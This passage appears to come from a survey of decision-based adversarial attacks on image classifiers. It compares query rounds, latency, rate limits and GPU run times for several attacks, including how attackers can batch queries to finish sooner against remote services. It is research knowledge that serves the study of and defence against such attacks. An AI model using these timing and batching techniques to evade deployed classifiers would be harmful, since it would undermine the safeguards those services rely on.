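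They also found that recent claims of complete robustness failed under harder tests. Adding random resizing and cropping to the detectors reduced the attacks' success rates by up to 26.5%. In their tests the attacker could see the classifier's scores, so the success rates don't apply directly to decision-based attacks.

### Queries that can run at the same time

Two attacks with the same query count can take very different amounts of time. Speed depends on the number of rounds, meaning how many times the attack has to wait for answers before continuing. HopSkipJumpAttack can submit a whole batch of probes at once, because no probe depends on another's answer. But its boundary search, like almost every step of SurFree, needs each answer before it can choose the next image.

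The next table estimates the rounds from the query counts for single updates. It assumes that Sign-OPT tries three step lengths per update and that ADBA submits its two candidates together.

| Attack | Rounds in 1,000 queries | Rounds in 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 170 | 1,200 |
| Sign-OPT | 230 | 4,700 |
| ADBA | 500 | 10,000 |
| SurFree, RayS, Boundary Attack | 1,000 | 20,000 |

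If a service takes 0.2 seconds to answer, SurFree waits 67 minutes for 20,000 queries and HopSkipJumpAttack waits 4 minutes. A rate limit can reduce HopSkipJumpAttack's advantage. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries took at least 11 minutes however the attack grouped them.

An attacker can also use more queries to finish sooner. Submitting three evenly spaced points at once cuts the search interval to a quarter, so a boundary search that takes 26 queries one at a time can be done in 13 rounds with 39 queries. The attack with the lowest query count therefore may not be the fastest.

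Duwe and colleagues measured run times for 30,000 queries per ImageNet image on a single H100 graphics processor.

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| DACES | 25 |
| CGBA-H | 75 |
| Triangle Attack | 126 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 300 |

The Evolutionary Attack creates only one new image per iteration, so it can't make good use of a processor built to classify many images together. DACES creates a whole generation of images at a time. HopSkipJumpAttack took 4,743 seconds, but it ran on an ordinary processor without graphics hardware. DACES took 4,332 seconds on that kind of processor, which is less than 10% faster. These times are for attacks on a classifier that the experimenter runs locally. Against a remote service, the delay per round and the rate limit would matter more than the speed of the attacker's processor.

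A query count doesn't include the time spent computing gradients on surrogate models, because the attacker does this locally. Suya and colleagues compared attacks that craft perturbations entirely on surrogates, giving each the same amount of time instead of the same number of iterations. Some of the faster attacks then ran for more iterations and reached higher success rates.
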